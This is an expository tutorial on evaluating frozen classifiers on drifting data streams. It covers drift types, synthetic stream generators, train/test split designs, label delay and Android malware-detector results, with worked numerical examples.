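# Hold-out evaluation of classifiers on simulated data streams

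## What a stream is and what a hold-out test on it can tell you

A classifier is a function that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, a spam filter labels an email "spam" or "legitimate", and a misuse filter similarly classifies requests to an online service. Most classifiers come from a learning algorithm, which builds a classifier from labelled examples. Anyone who means to rely on a classifier wants to know how often it will be wrong.

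A hold-out test is the standard way to find out how often a classifier makes mistakes on examples it wasn't trained on. The evaluator keeps some labelled examples (the hold-out set) out of training and counts the classifier's mistakes on them. For a spam filter, the hold-out set could be 1,000 emails that a person has sorted by hand and that weren't used to build the filter.

Email arrives as a data stream, a sequence of labelled examples (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂), … in time order that may never end. Here x stands for what the filter can read in an email (words, sender, links) and y for its label, 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate. Streams are awkward because, as Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015) point out in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, a model built only on data from before some moment has to work on data from after it. Evaluators normally cut a stream into batches, runs of consecutive examples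 treated as one unit, such as a day's mail. The concept is the relation between inputs and labels that holds during some stretch; in January, for example, messages that offer cheap loans are spam. If a company trains a filter on January's mail and leaves its weights, thresholds and preprocessing unchanged for the rest of the year, the filter is a frozen model, and the natural hold-out set is the mail from February onward.

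### Reading the scores

Suppose a test batch holds 1,000 messages, 200 of them spam. The filter blocks 180 of the spam messages and 40 of the 800 legitimate ones.

| Term | Meaning | In this batch |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | share of examples in the positive class, here spam | 200/1,000 = 20% |
| True positive rate | share of the spam that the filter blocks | 180/200 = 90% |
| False positive rate | share of the legitimate mail that the filter blocks | 40/800 = 5% |
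| Precision | share of the blocked mail that really is spam | 180/220 = 82% |
| Accuracy | share of all messages that the filter gets right | 940/1,000 = 94% |
| Standard error of the accuracy | typical gap between measured and true accuracy that comes from the luck of the sample | √(0.94 × 0.06/1,000) = 0.75 points |

Most people quote accuracy, which depends on prevalence as well as on the filter. If π is prevalence, accuracy = π × (true positive rate) + (1 − π) × (1 − false positive rate). If spam falls to 5% of the mail and the filter stays the same, its accuracy rises to 94.75% and its precision drops to 49%. A filter that blocks nothing would have an accuracy of 95%. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026) warn more generally, in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, that always guessing the majority class yields a near-zero error rate when the classes are very uneven. Prati and de Faria (2026), in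 *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, prove that the true and false positive rates do not depend on prevalence, so long as the mail within each class stays the same. Precision does depend on it, and so does accuracy unless the filter is equally good on both classes. An evaluator who reports only accuracy can therefore report a decline or an improvement when the filter's behaviour has not changed.

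The standard error is calculated by treating each message as a coin toss that the filter gets right or wrong. The true accuracy lies within two standard errors of the measured one about nineteen times in twenty, which here means between 92.5% and 95.5%. The true positive rate is measured on only 200 messages, so its standard error is 2.1 points, nearly three times as large. In *On evaluating stream learning algorithms*, Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues (2012) calculate that 18,444 messages are enough to estimate an error rate to within one point with 95% confidence, using a bound that holds for any error rate. For a filter that errs about 6% of the time, the coin-toss formula needs only some 2,200. Both figures assume that messages are independent, but spam comes in campaigns. A thousand near-copies of one message provide much less information than a thousand unrelated messages, so the real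 uncertainty is usually larger than the formula gives.

No spam filter reaches 100% accuracy, and on some streams none could. Suppose 10% of the mail consists of one identical line, "invoice attached", and 60% of those messages are spam. A filter that reads only the text does best by blocking them all, which is wrong for 40% of them. If the rest of the mail is perfectly separable, the lowest error rate any such filter could reach is 4%, which is called the Bayes error. Wrong labels also raise the lowest achievable error. Dietterich (1998) notes in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* that if a fixed fraction of the test labels is randomly wrong, no learning algorithm can get its error below that fraction. On a stream, the lowest achievable error can change over time. If a filter's accuracy falls from 94% to 90%, the filter may have gone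 out of date or the mail may have become harder for every filter to classify, and evaluators can't tell which from its score alone. They distinguish the two by comparing the filter with a retrained reference, a model of the same kind trained on data from the later period.

### Three kinds of drift

Drift is a change over time in the process that generates the stream. The joint distribution of inputs and labels factors as p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x), or as p(y) p(x|y), so there are three places to look for a change.

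The input distribution p(x) may change between two dates while p(y|x) stays the same. This is usually called covariate shift or virtual drift. For example, a firm opens a Spanish office and a third of its mail is now in Spanish, but the criteria for spam have not changed. A spam filter that is no longer updated may still make more errors, because more of the mail is now of a kind that was rare in its training data.

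The class proportions, p(y), may change while the distribution of features within each class, p(x|y), stays the same. For example, spam might double in December while the kinds of spam and legitimate mail stay the same. This is called prior probability shift, or label shift.

The relation p(y|x) may change, which most authors call real concept drift. For example, a service rewrites its rules, and a type of request that was acceptable on Monday is misuse on Tuesday, although the requests themselves look the same. Souza, dos Reis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* that nobody can detect this case without true labels, because p(x) has not changed.

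These kinds overlap. As Webb and colleagues observe, p(y) cannot change unless p(x) or p(y|x) also changes. For example, if the invoice line appears in 30% of spam and 5% of legitimate mail, and spam is 20% of all mail, then a message with the line is spam with probability 0.06/(0.06 + 0.04) = 60%, and the filter should block it. If spam falls to 10% of all mail, the probability becomes 0.03/(0.03 + 0.045) = 40%, and the filter should let the message through. The best decision changes even though spammers and legitimate senders each use the line as often as before. A frozen filter that keeps blocking the line misclassifies 4.5% of all mail, while one that lets it through would misclassify 3%.

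Papers use "concept" and "drift" loosely, so a reader has to check the definitions in each one. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) applies "concept drift" to any change in p(x, y), which covers all three kinds. Keeping "concept" for p(y|x) and "drift" for any of the three makes it easier to say which one happened. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) adds the condition that the change be unforeseeable, so a regular seasonal cycle counts as part of the concept. This distinction helps little with a frozen model, because a filter trained only on summer mail has had no training on Christmas mail, however predictable Christmas is.

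### Why a random split cannot test for drift

In an ordinary evaluation, the analyst shuffles all the examples and draws, say, 70% for training and 30% for testing. This assumes that the examples are identically distributed, meaning that p(x, y) is the same at every date, which rules out all three kinds of drift. If the stream drifts, shuffling spreads examples from every period evenly across both sets. The score then estimates performance on new mail drawn from the same mix of past months, but no future month will have that mix.

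This can be far off. Suppose newsletters from one provider make up a fifth of the mail. They are all legitimate through June, but spammers take over the provider in July, and all its newsletters are spam from then on. The filter classifies all other mail correctly.

- Trained on January to June and then frozen, it scores 100% on held-out mail from those months and 80% from July on.
- Trained on a random sample of the whole year, it has newsletters with both labels in equal number, can be right about only half of them, and scores 90%.
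- If the newsletters carry any trace of their date, a flexible learner can use it to tell the two halves apart, and the random split gives 100%.

Published comparisons differ on how much a random split raises scores relative to a split by time. In *SEROA* (2026), three classifiers of encrypted network traffic exceeded 90% macro-F1 (precision and true positive rate combined, then averaged over classes) on a random split. They fell to between 20% and 50% on a split by time, but their pretrained layers were also frozen for that run, which may explain part of the drop. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) compares the two splits for models that predict clicks on advertisements. From one starting date, all three models scored about 0.014 higher on the random split in AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. From another date,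 the gap was under 0.001 in either direction. A random split does no harm when the data change little between training and test, but it doesn't show whether they changed.

A random split can also lead to choosing the wrong model. In *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026), which predicts a quantity rather than a class, two families of models switched ranks when the split changed from random to chronological. Under the random split, nearly every test observation had close neighbours in time in the training set, which rewards models for filling gaps between known points. No split can reveal drift in a single snapshot, as *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) notes.

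### Three questions, three experiments

"Does this classifier hold up over time?" can mean at least three things. Dietterich separates two of them when he distinguishes a classifier from a learning algorithm. His example of a classifier is the single one shipped inside an instrument for sorting blood cells. His example of a learning algorithm is the one an email program uses to relearn its junk rules from whatever the user flags. The third meaning is about change in the distribution, which his statistical tests don't cover because they assume the distribution is fixed.

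A hold-out test on a stream measures how well one particular model, trained once and then frozen, does on later batches. The result varies by chance mainly because of which messages land in the test. It reflects only the changes that occurred during the test period, and *Classification*, a chapter of the handbook to the stream-learning software MOA, warns that a hold-out taken when the stream is changing little may overestimate performance.

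To test how well a learning method keeps up with a stream, the evaluator must let it update as labels come in instead of freezing it. In prequential evaluation, the evaluator scores the method on each batch before using that batch for training, allowing for the delay before true labels arrive. A poor score for a frozen model doesn't show whether the method would keep up if it could update.

To find out which of two classifiers withstands change better, you need to test both on the same streams after the same training window, and you need a reference score for each from its own training period. *Drift Happens* (2026) gets this reference by holding back 30% of every time slice. The experiment needs many streams, because a stream with one change in it provides only one observation of how the two classifiers respond to change, even if it contains a million messages.

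The answers can easily point in different directions. Take two filters with these invented accuracies:

| | Training period, held-out mail | Later mail, frozen | Later mail, updated on every batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 96% | 84% | 93% |
| Filter B | 91% | 86% | 89% |

B is the better filter to freeze, and it also loses less (5 points against A's 12), but A is better for a team that can retrain every day. A report that gives only one column, under the heading "robustness", will mislead some readers.

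In *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) ran the first two experiments on the same five real datasets, which ranged from school yearbook photographs to hospital records. One protocol used a single fixed split in time, and the other trained at each time step and tested on the next few. Under both, performance fell by 20% on average between the training period and later data. The team included only datasets that showed a substantial drop, so this figure is not an estimate of how fast classifiers get worse in general.

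### Why simulate, and what simulation leaves out

With real data, the evaluator rarely knows whether or when the concept changed. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, note that drift shows up only indirectly, typically through a classifier's errors. This is a problem if that classifier is the one being tested. Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, add that a hold-out set should come from the current concept, but the evaluator can't always tell which examples belong to it.

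A stream generator, a program that draws labelled examples from distributions the experimenter has chosen, removes both problems. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) uses streams of 100,000 examples with the change at example 50,000. Every stream changes from the same first concept to the same second one, instantly in half the streams and over 10,000 examples in the other half. Any difference in results between matching streams, beyond chance, is then due to the speed of the change, which could not be isolated this way with a real mailbox.

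Simulation can also produce many independent streams from the same setting, whereas a real mail server has only one history. Komorniczak (2026), in *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?*, fitted classifiers on the first batch of 200 examples, replaced them only when a simulated alarm went off, and repeated this on 500 streams, 50 for each of ten settings.

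Simulated streams sacrifice realism. Komorniczak concedes that synthetic concepts may not represent real data reliably. *CaDrift* (2026) criticizes most generators for drawing independent examples from one fixed distribution between changes. Such a stream has no spam campaigns or quiet weekends, so the standard error looks more trustworthy in simulation than it will be in use. Ordinary generators also don't simulate how spammers respond to the filter. The size of any fall in performance depends on how large a change the experimenter chose. A simulation can show that filter A copes worse than filter B with an abrupt change of a given size, but not how often such changes occur in real inboxes.

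### The order of work

An evaluator who has settled on a simulated hold-out test goes through roughly these steps.

1. Write down which of the three questions the test is to answer, and what size of fall would matter.
2. Build the stream: choose the concepts, the change points, the prevalence, and the number and size of the batches.
3. Divide it by time into a training window and later test batches, with some examples from the training period held back as a reference.
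4. Train the classifier and freeze everything, including the decision threshold and any scaling of the inputs.
5. Score each later batch separately, with true and false positive rates beside accuracy, and a standard error for each.
6. Train a retrained reference on later data, and an updating version of the model if the second question is the one at issue.
7. Repeat the whole run with new random seeds for both the stream and the learner, then average.
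8. Decide whether performance has fallen, by comparing the drop with the spread between runs and with what the retrained reference achieved.

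## Building a simulated stream

To build a stream, an experimenter picks a labelling rule, draws inputs at random, labels them by the rule, flips some labels as noise, and decides when the rule will change. Most experimenters use a ready-made generator from MOA or a Python library, and its default settings largely determine how hard the stream is to classify and how much accuracy a model can lose once it is no longer updated.

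### Rule, inputs and noise

SEA is about the simplest generator in common use. It draws three numbers independently and uniformly between 0 and 10. The label is 1 if the first two add up to more than a threshold θ and 0 otherwise, so the third number is irrelevant. SEA's four numbered functions differ only in the threshold, which is 8, 9, 7 and 9.5 respectively. By default, MOA flips 10% of the labels at random, so even a perfect classifier scores only 90%.

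The rule is simple enough that you can calculate how much a change will lower a classifier's accuracy before running anything. The first two numbers add up to θ or less in θ²/200 of the inputs, which is 32% at θ = 8 and 24.5% at θ = 7. Switching from function 1 to function 3 therefore relabels 7.5% of the inputs. A frozen classifier that had learned function 1 perfectly is then right on only 10% of those inputs and 90% of the rest, or 84% overall.

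| Switch of SEA function | Threshold | Inputs relabelled | Accuracy of a perfect frozen classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 9 to 9.5 | 4.6% | 90% to 86.3% |
| 1 to 3 | 8 to 7 | 7.5% | 90% to 84.0% |
| 3 to 2 | 7 to 9 | 16.0% | 90% to 77.2% |
| 3 to 4 | 7 to 9.5 | 20.6% | 90% to 73.5% |

*Tutorial 5* (Gomes and Bifet, 2017), a guide to simulating drift in MOA, uses the switch from 3 to 2. Switching from 2 to 4 instead, with the same generator and classifier, would produce less than a third of the fall in accuracy. Other generators allow much larger changes. The Sine generator in scikit-multiflow, a Python library for data streams, labels points by whether they lie below a sine curve, and can also reverse every label. If the stream switches to the reversed labels, the accuracy of a classifier that was right 95% of the time drops to 5%.

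AGRAWAL generates loan applicants with nine attributes, such as age, salary and education, and sorts them into two groups by one of ten fixed rules. Its noise shifts the numeric attributes slightly but does not change the labels. Here are four of the rules, with income meaning salary plus commission. The shares follow from the ranges the generator draws from. For instance, it draws salary uniformly from 20,000 to 150,000.

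| Function | An applicant is in group A if | Share in group A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | age is under 40, or 60 and over | 67% |
| 4 | salary falls in a band 50,000 wide, whose position depends on age and education | 38% |
| 7 | two-thirds of income, minus a fifth of the loan, exceeds 20,000 | 49% |
| 10 | two-thirds of income, plus a fifth of home equity, minus 5,000 per level of education, exceeds 10,000 | over 99% |

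Switching the rule also changes the prevalence, sometimes greatly. A useless classifier that puts everybody in group A would go from 49% accuracy under function 7 to more than 99% under function 10, which would look like a strong recovery from drift on an accuracy plot.

One remedy is to fix the class proportions. *When Does Oversampling Help?* held the ratio of rare to common class at 1:9, 2:8 or 3:7 throughout each SEA stream, including across the change. If SEA's inputs are uniform, the threshold determines the prevalence, so keeping prevalence constant requires drawing the inputs unevenly, and differently for each concept. The input distribution p(x) then changes along with the rule. An experimenter has to decide whether to hold prevalence or p(x) constant, and report that choice.

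### How the new concept takes over

In an abrupt change, every example from some point onward follows the new rule. In a gradual change, the generator tosses a weighted coin for each example to decide whether the old or the new concept will produce it. The usual weight is a sigmoid, which scikit-multiflow's *ConceptDriftStream* defines by a change point p and a width w:

f(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−4(t − p)/w))

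Here f(t) is the probability that example t comes from the new concept. With p = 50,000 and w = 10,000:

- at t = 45,000, f = 1/(1 + e²) = 11.9%
- at t = 50,000, f = 1/(1 + e⁰) = 50%
- at t = 55,000, f = 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 88.1%

The transition extends beyond the "width" on both sides. A training window that stops at 45,000, supposedly just before the change begins, already contains about 320 examples of the new concept, roughly 100 of them among its last 1,000. Gomes and Bifet write that all examples come from the new concept once the window is over, but by this formula nearly one in eight still comes from the old one at that point. The documentation of CapyMOA, a Python library that wraps MOA, is inconsistent. Its page on gradual drift describes the default sigmoid as finishing inside the window, while its page on concepts describes the old concept as continuing after the window ends. A linear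 ramp with the same p and w does start at 45,000 and stop at 55,000. It is safest to store, with every example, which concept produced it.

In an incremental change, the labelling rule itself changes a little at a time. A hyperplane generator labels an example by whether a weighted sum of its features passes a threshold, and it shifts the weights slightly after each example, which rotates the boundary. Gomes and Bifet set the shift at 0.01 per example for a plain incremental change and 0.001 for a subtle one. A radial basis function generator (RandomRBF) scatters examples around a few dozen centres, each belonging to a class. To produce drift, scikit-multiflow moves some of the centres at a set speed.

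People often confuse gradual and incremental change. In Komorniczak's distinction, a batch contains a mixture of old and new examples during gradual change, and examples from an intermediate concept during incremental change. The difference matters for a hold-out test. If SEA goes from θ = 8 to θ = 7, for example, then at the halfway point a gradual stream mixes the two rules equally, while an incremental stream uses θ = 7.5.

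| Halfway through the change | Perfect classifier for the old concept, frozen | Best any classifier could do |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 87.0% | 87.0% |
| Incremental | 86.9% | 90.0% |

The frozen classifier scores the same in the gradual and incremental streams. A retrained reference classifier would score three points higher in the incremental stream, but no classifier could do better in the gradual one, because inputs there with a sum between 7 and 8 are equally likely to have either label.

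In a recurring change, an old concept returns. A frozen model then regains its accuracy without being updated, so a test batch that happens to fall in the returning concept makes the model look robust.

*A Framework for Generating Data to Simulate Changing Environments*, by Narasimhamurthy and Kuncheva, generates all four patterns with one method. It uses a set of sources, each with a fixed distribution and a mixing proportion that varies with time. To produce each example, the program picks a source according to the current proportions and draws once from it. A source's proportion jumps from 0 to 1 in an abrupt change and shifts little by little in a gradual one. An incremental change needs a long chain of sources, each slightly different from the last. For a recurring change, the proportions repeat with some period. The paper's example of abrupt substitution is STAGGER, an old benchmark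 of coloured blocks with 40 examples each of three concepts, such as "small and red" followed by "green or circular".

### A complete specification

Verma, Nowak-Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Tabular Foundation Models on Data Streams*, describe their synthetic streams fully enough to rebuild most of them. A tabular foundation model is a neural network pretrained once on a very large number of artificial tables. To classify a new row, it reads a set of labelled rows supplied along with it, and its weights stay as they are. The study compares such models with conventional stream learners on five real streams and these four synthetic ones:

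| Type of change | Generator | Length | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt | AGRAWAL, functions 1, 4, 7, 10 | 30,000 | switches at 7,500, 15,000 and 22,500 |
| Gradual | SEA, function 1 to 3 | 100,000 | centred on 50,000, width 10,000 |
| Incremental | RandomRBF, 50 centres, 10 features, 5 classes | 100,000 | every centre moves 0.0001 per example |
| Recurring | three random decision trees, 10 features | 60,000 | switches every 5,000, four visits to each tree |

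The table shows that the SEA stream is nearly useless for ranking methods by how well they adapt. With MOA's default noise, a perfect classifier for function 1 that never adapted would average 87% accuracy over the whole stream, and the best achievable average is just under 90%. The study's fourteen learning methods scored between 86.5% and 89.4%. Verma and colleagues remark that the gradual and incremental streams separated almost none of the methods, and these figures explain why for the gradual stream.

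The AGRAWAL stream ends on function 10, where almost everyone is in group A. The study notes that the stream's later changes lead to easier concepts and are less informative. The RandomRBF stream drifts fast, with each centre travelling a distance of 1, the full range of a feature, in 10,000 examples. Because each type of change has its own generator, nobody can conclude from these streams that recurring change is harder than gradual change, as Verma and colleagues point out. *When Does Oversampling Help?* avoids this problem by using the same pair of concepts at both speeds of change.

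The length of each concept should be chosen as carefully as its rule. In the experiments of *CaDrift*, the tabular foundation model TabPFN kept the latest 1,000 examples in memory. On a stream whose concepts lasted 500 examples, it averaged 68.8%, against 87.8% for an adaptive random forest, a group of decision trees that replaces members when they go out of date. On another stream, with ten concepts in 10,000 examples, TabPFN scored 86.0% and the forest 67.0%. The two streams also differed in their features and classes, so concept length may not explain the whole reversal, but *CaDrift* attributes TabPFN's poor performance on the shorter concepts to having examples from two concepts in memory at once.

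Models pretrained on artificial tables may also have trained on output from the generator later used to test them. Verma and colleagues report that none of their four synthetic generators appears in the pretraining data of any model they trained. But they trained only small models, for a side experiment on speed, and their check does not cover the top-ranked models in the main comparison, which came from other groups. Google released the overall winner, TabFM, without a technical report. This does not affect TabFM's lead on the real streams, but its scores on the synthetic ones call for more caution.

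### Starting from real data

The alternative to inventing a concept is to take real data and introduce the change artificially. Experimenters do this in several ways:

| Method | What it preserves | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt some attributes or labels from a chosen point on | real features and, before that point, real relations between them | information, so the task itself gets harder |
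| Sort the rows by one feature, then hide that feature | every row and its label | the original order |
| Remove a class, or add a new one | the rows within each class | the real class proportions |
| Join two data sets end to end | everything inside each | any resemblance to a change that could happen |
| Resample real items by date | real items and the real direction of change | bursts, volumes and often prevalence |
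| Resample real items by popularity | how often people met each item | variety, because a few items fill the stream |

Narasimhamurthy and Kuncheva list removing classes and altering labels as the existing practice. They consider this practice relatively poor and propose sorting the data by a hidden feature. MOA's *Streams* includes a software class that joins data sets even if their attributes and classes differ.

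Corruption, which Abbasian and colleagues applied to attributes, is the method most likely to mislead in a hold-out test. Suppose one attribute completely determines a balanced binary label, and the experimenter replaces it with a random value in 20% of the later rows. No classifier can do better than guess on those rows, so the best possible accuracy drops from 100% to 90%. A frozen model that falls to 90% is still up to date, and retraining would not improve it. This design provides a useful measure of tolerance to bad inputs, but it does not measure resistance to a changed concept.

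Resampling keeps the items real, and suits text because no one has a convincing generator of new concepts for it. JailbreaksOverTime, a stream of requests to chatbots, is built this way. The danger is that the same item can appear in both the training and test sets. If an experimenter draws 1,000 training items and 1,000 test items with replacement from the same pool of 1,000, about 63% of the test items will also be in the training set. Drawing by popularity increases the overlap, since the most popular items are nearly certain to be in both sets. Using a separate pool for each period solves part of the problem, but only if the experimenter removes items that appear in more than one period.

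A newer approach fits a generator to a real stream. In *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026) took the first 22,656 rows of a well-known Australian electricity data set, inferred which variables influence which, and trained small neural networks to imitate each link. The generator can produce any number of rows, with changes wherever the experimenter puts them. It reproduced the cycles of the two variables at the start of the causal chain (the day and the time of day) but missed the seasonal patterns of many others. As a rough test of realism, the team gave learners generated rows before the real ones. With immediate labels, 10,000 generated rows raised TabPFN's accuracy on the next 500 real examples from 80.1% to 85.8%. With labels arriving 100 examples late, the same number of generated rows lowered the accuracy of another method, IncA-DES, by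 10.8 points over the next 100 real examples.

### Examples that depend on one another

The main weakness of SEA, AGRAWAL and similar generators is still that they draw examples independently between changes. A quick test of how far real streams differ is to predict that each label will repeat the previous one. In the results of Verma and colleagues, this prediction is right 56% of the time on the SEA stream, as expected from independent draws with those class proportions. On the electricity stream it is right 85% of the time, compared with the 51% expected under independence.

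The CaDrift paper reports a formal version of this check, the Ljung-Box test, which looks for correlation between a series and its own recent past. The test found no such correlation in SEA or Sine. In RandomRBF, it found some in two of the four features but not in the labels. In the electricity data and a set of daily weather records, every feature and the label were strongly correlated with their past.

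CaDrift builds its streams from a causal graph, in which the program computes each variable from its causes plus noise, and it adds dependence over time in two places. For a variable with no causes, the value at time t is

x(t) = (1 − α) x(t−1) + αθ + N(t)

where θ is now a fresh random draw and has nothing to do with SEA's threshold. A small α makes the value move slowly. The noise has a memory of its own:

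N(t) = ρ N(t−1) + ε(t)

with ε(t) a fresh random shock. Variables further down the graph receive noise of the same kind, and the dependence passes along the graph to the label. The team's test streams use α = 0.05 and ρ = 0.5. In a trial of the parts separately, the slow-moving average alone left the label uncorrelated with its past, while noise with ρ as low as 0.1 was enough to make every feature and the label correlated.

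A batch of dependent examples provides less information than the same number of independent ones. With α = 0.05 and no other noise, the correlation between two values of a feature takes about 14 examples to fall by half, and 1,000 consecutive values estimate the feature's average about as precisely as 26 independent values. A classifier's mistakes are usually less correlated than its inputs. But even if neighbouring mistakes have a correlation of 0.3, decreasing geometrically with distance, the standard error for the spam filter's batch of 1,000 messages rises from 0.75 to 1.0 percentage points.

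The extended version of CaDrift that Barboza and colleagues describe adds a sine wave for daily or yearly cycles. It also lets the experimenter choose which link in the causal graph will change, and this choice can leave a classifier's accuracy almost unaffected. In one of their graphs, some features were effects of the label, as symptoms are effects of an illness. When the team changed how the label depended on its causes, a decision tree that kept learning lost hardly any accuracy if the links were linear, apparently because it could infer the label from its effects. A generator like SEA can't produce this situation because its features only cause the label.

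Conclusions drawn from simulated streams may not hold on real data. *When Does Oversampling Help?* used six SEA streams to recommend which methods were worth the computation they required, but those recommendations did not hold on six real streams.

### What to record

Someone else should be able to regenerate the stream exactly. For a SEA stream like the one above, a sufficient record looks like this:

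| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Generator and software version | SEA in CapyMOA 0.13 |
| Parameters | function 1 (θ = 8), then function 3 (θ = 7) |
| Change points | p = 50,000, w = 10,000, sigmoid |
| Noise | 10% of labels flipped |
| Prevalence of label 1, after noise | 64% before the change, 70% after |
| Dependence over time | none within a concept |
| Length and batch size | 100,000 examples in batches of 1,000 |
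| Seeds | one for the stream and one for the learner, for every run |

Separate seeds make it possible to repeat the experiment on fresh streams without also changing the learner's own randomness.

It is best to save the command that ran, because a written description of the stream can be wrong. CapyMOA's *Simulating Concept Drifts with the DriftStream API* describes a stream whose first change has a width of 1,000, but the MOA command printed below it sets the width to 1. Positions are also easy to misread, because when one MOA drift stream is nested inside another as the new concept, MOA counts its change point from the start of the inner stream. Gomes and Bifet give the position 25,000 three times in one command, and the changes occur at about 25,000, 50,000 and 75,000.

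A new seed does not always change the concept. Komorniczak produced abrupt changes in four generators by restarting them with a new seed. This gives a hyperplane new weights and RandomRBF new centres, so the concept changes. But AGRAWAL and Sine have numbered rules, and a new seed alone only draws new examples under the old rule. A stream built that way would contain no change, and every frozen model tested on it would look robust. One can catch this error by applying the old rule to a few thousand examples from after the change, with noise switched off, and counting how often it disagrees with their labels. For SEA going from function 1 to function 3, the disagreement rate should be close to 7.5%.

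## Dividing the stream into training and test blocks

The evaluator decides which examples in the stream to use for training and which to hold out for testing. As an example, a SEA stream has ten equal batches and switches from function 1 to function 3 after batch 7. A classifier that has learned function 1 perfectly scores 90% before the switch and 84% after it. The table shows the scores, under different splits, of a learner that always finds the best single rule for its training data. T marks a training batch, E a test batch, and B a batch that supplies examples to both sets.

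| Split | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 70/30 | B | B | B | B | B | B | B | B | B | B | 88.2% |
| Alternating examples | B | B | B | B | B | B | B | B | B | B | 88.2% |
| Positional, 70/30 | T | T | T | T | T | T | T | E | E | E | 84.0% |
| Positional, one-batch gap | T | T | T | T | T | T | – | E | E | E | 84.0% |
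| Rolling origin, round 1 | T | T | T | T | E | E | – | – | – | – | 90.0% |
| Rolling origin, round 2 | – | – | T | T | T | T | E | E | – | – | 87.0% |
| Rolling origin, round 3 | – | – | – | – | T | T | T | T | E | E | 84.0% |

The stream and the learner are the same in every row.

### What each split measures

A random split draws training examples from every batch, including the last, so it can't test for drift. Evaluators sometimes use one by accident because scikit-learn's train_test_split, a standard Python function for dividing data, shuffles by default.

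An alternating split trains on every second example and tests on the rest. On SEA, which draws its examples independently, this is equivalent to a random split. On a stream with dependence over time, the score mostly measures how well the model fills small gaps, because every test example sits between two training examples. In the electricity data described earlier, 85% of labels match the previous one, so a model that can work out when an example arrived could score 85% by copying a neighbour's label. Alternation is still useful inside the training window, where it provides the reference score from the training period, but holding back whole runs of examples is better when they are dependent.

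A positional split uses everything before a cut for training and what follows for testing. It measures what most people want to know about a frozen model, which is how it would have performed after the date it was trained, but the result applies only to that date.

It also assumes that every label in the training window was known on that date. In practice, an example's true label often becomes known only some time after the example arrives, and this lag is called the label delay. A bank may learn only weeks later that a payment was fraudulent. *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) separates labels that arrive at once, labels that arrive late (after a fixed or a random delay) and labels that never arrive. With a fixed delay, the evaluator drops every training example whose label would still have been missing, which leaves a gap before the test. If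 batches hold 1,000 examples and each label arrives 2,500 examples late, a model trained at the end of batch 7 can use only the first 4,500 examples.

The gap between the training and test blocks can change the result. Suppose the SEA stream had switched rules after batch 3 instead. Without a delay, the learner trains on three old batches and four new ones, learns the new rule and scores 90%. If labels take two batches to arrive, it can train only on batches 1 to 5, most of which follow the old rule, and it scores 84%.

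A delay that varies is harder to handle because the labels that have arrived are rarely a fair sample. If customers have reported only half of last month's fraud, and the bank treats everything unreported as legitimate, a true fraud rate of 2% looks like 1% in the newest data. This distorts both recent training and recent test batches. Prati and de Faria count each unlabelled example using the classifier's class probabilities until its label arrives, so any bias depends on how accurate those probabilities are. On real data, their method recovered the true positive rate in some settings but only partly corrected precision.

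In a simulation, the evaluator has every label and only needs to withhold each one until it is due. *When Does Oversampling Help?* keeps examples in a queue until then, and scores each example on the prediction made when the example arrived. A frozen model would make the same prediction later, so a delay affects only its training. Delays can be more harmful to a model that keeps learning. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024) cites an experiment in which a delay of 1,000 examples markedly lowered the performance of two such models.

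Even when labels arrive immediately, a short gap between the training and test blocks helps if neighbouring examples are dependent. With CaDrift's setting of α = 0.05 and no other noise, the correlation between two values of a feature is below 0.01 once they are 100 examples apart.

Rolling-origin evaluation repeats the positional split with the training window moved forward each time, and trains a fresh model in every round. It tests whether the result depends on the chosen date. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on each year of Android apps from 2014 to 2018 that had a following year to test on, and found that scores varied with the training year. A fixed window length is best, because a growing window also gives later models more data. Test batches from one round can legitimately be used for training in a later round. But an evaluator who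 chooses the model's settings by their average score over all the rounds, and then reports that same average, has tuned on the test data.

### Malware detectors and the TESSERACT constraints

Android malware research offers a well-documented case of the split changing the ranking. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, set three constraints on the division of a data set:

1. Every training example must be older than every test example.
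2. Within each test period, the malware and the harmless apps must come from the same stretch of time. The same should hold for training.
3. The share of malware in the test data must be close to its share in real use.

For Android, the original *TESSERACT* used a malware share of 10%, chosen from estimates that ranged from 6% to 18.8%. It then tested three published detectors on 129,728 apps. Drebin is a linear model, MaMaDroid is a random forest that uses patterns in how an app's functions call one another, and the third, later called DeepDrebin, is a deep network with Drebin's inputs. The random comparison was ten-fold cross-validation, which shuffles the data into ten parts and tests on each in turn. In the time-ordered comparison, the models were trained on data from 2014 and not updated afterwards. The extended *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) repeated the work for two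 of the detectors on 259,230 apps, with a test period of four years.

The scores below are F1, the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate. Each time-ordered score is an average of monthly scores (the area under time).

| Study and detector | Random ten-fold | Next 24 months | Next 48 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendlebury: Drebin | 0.91 | 0.58 | – |
| Pendlebury: MaMaDroid | 0.83 | 0.32 | – |
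| Pendlebury: DeepDrebin | similar to Drebin | 0.64 | – |
| Kan: Drebin | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Kan: DeepDrebin | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.49 |

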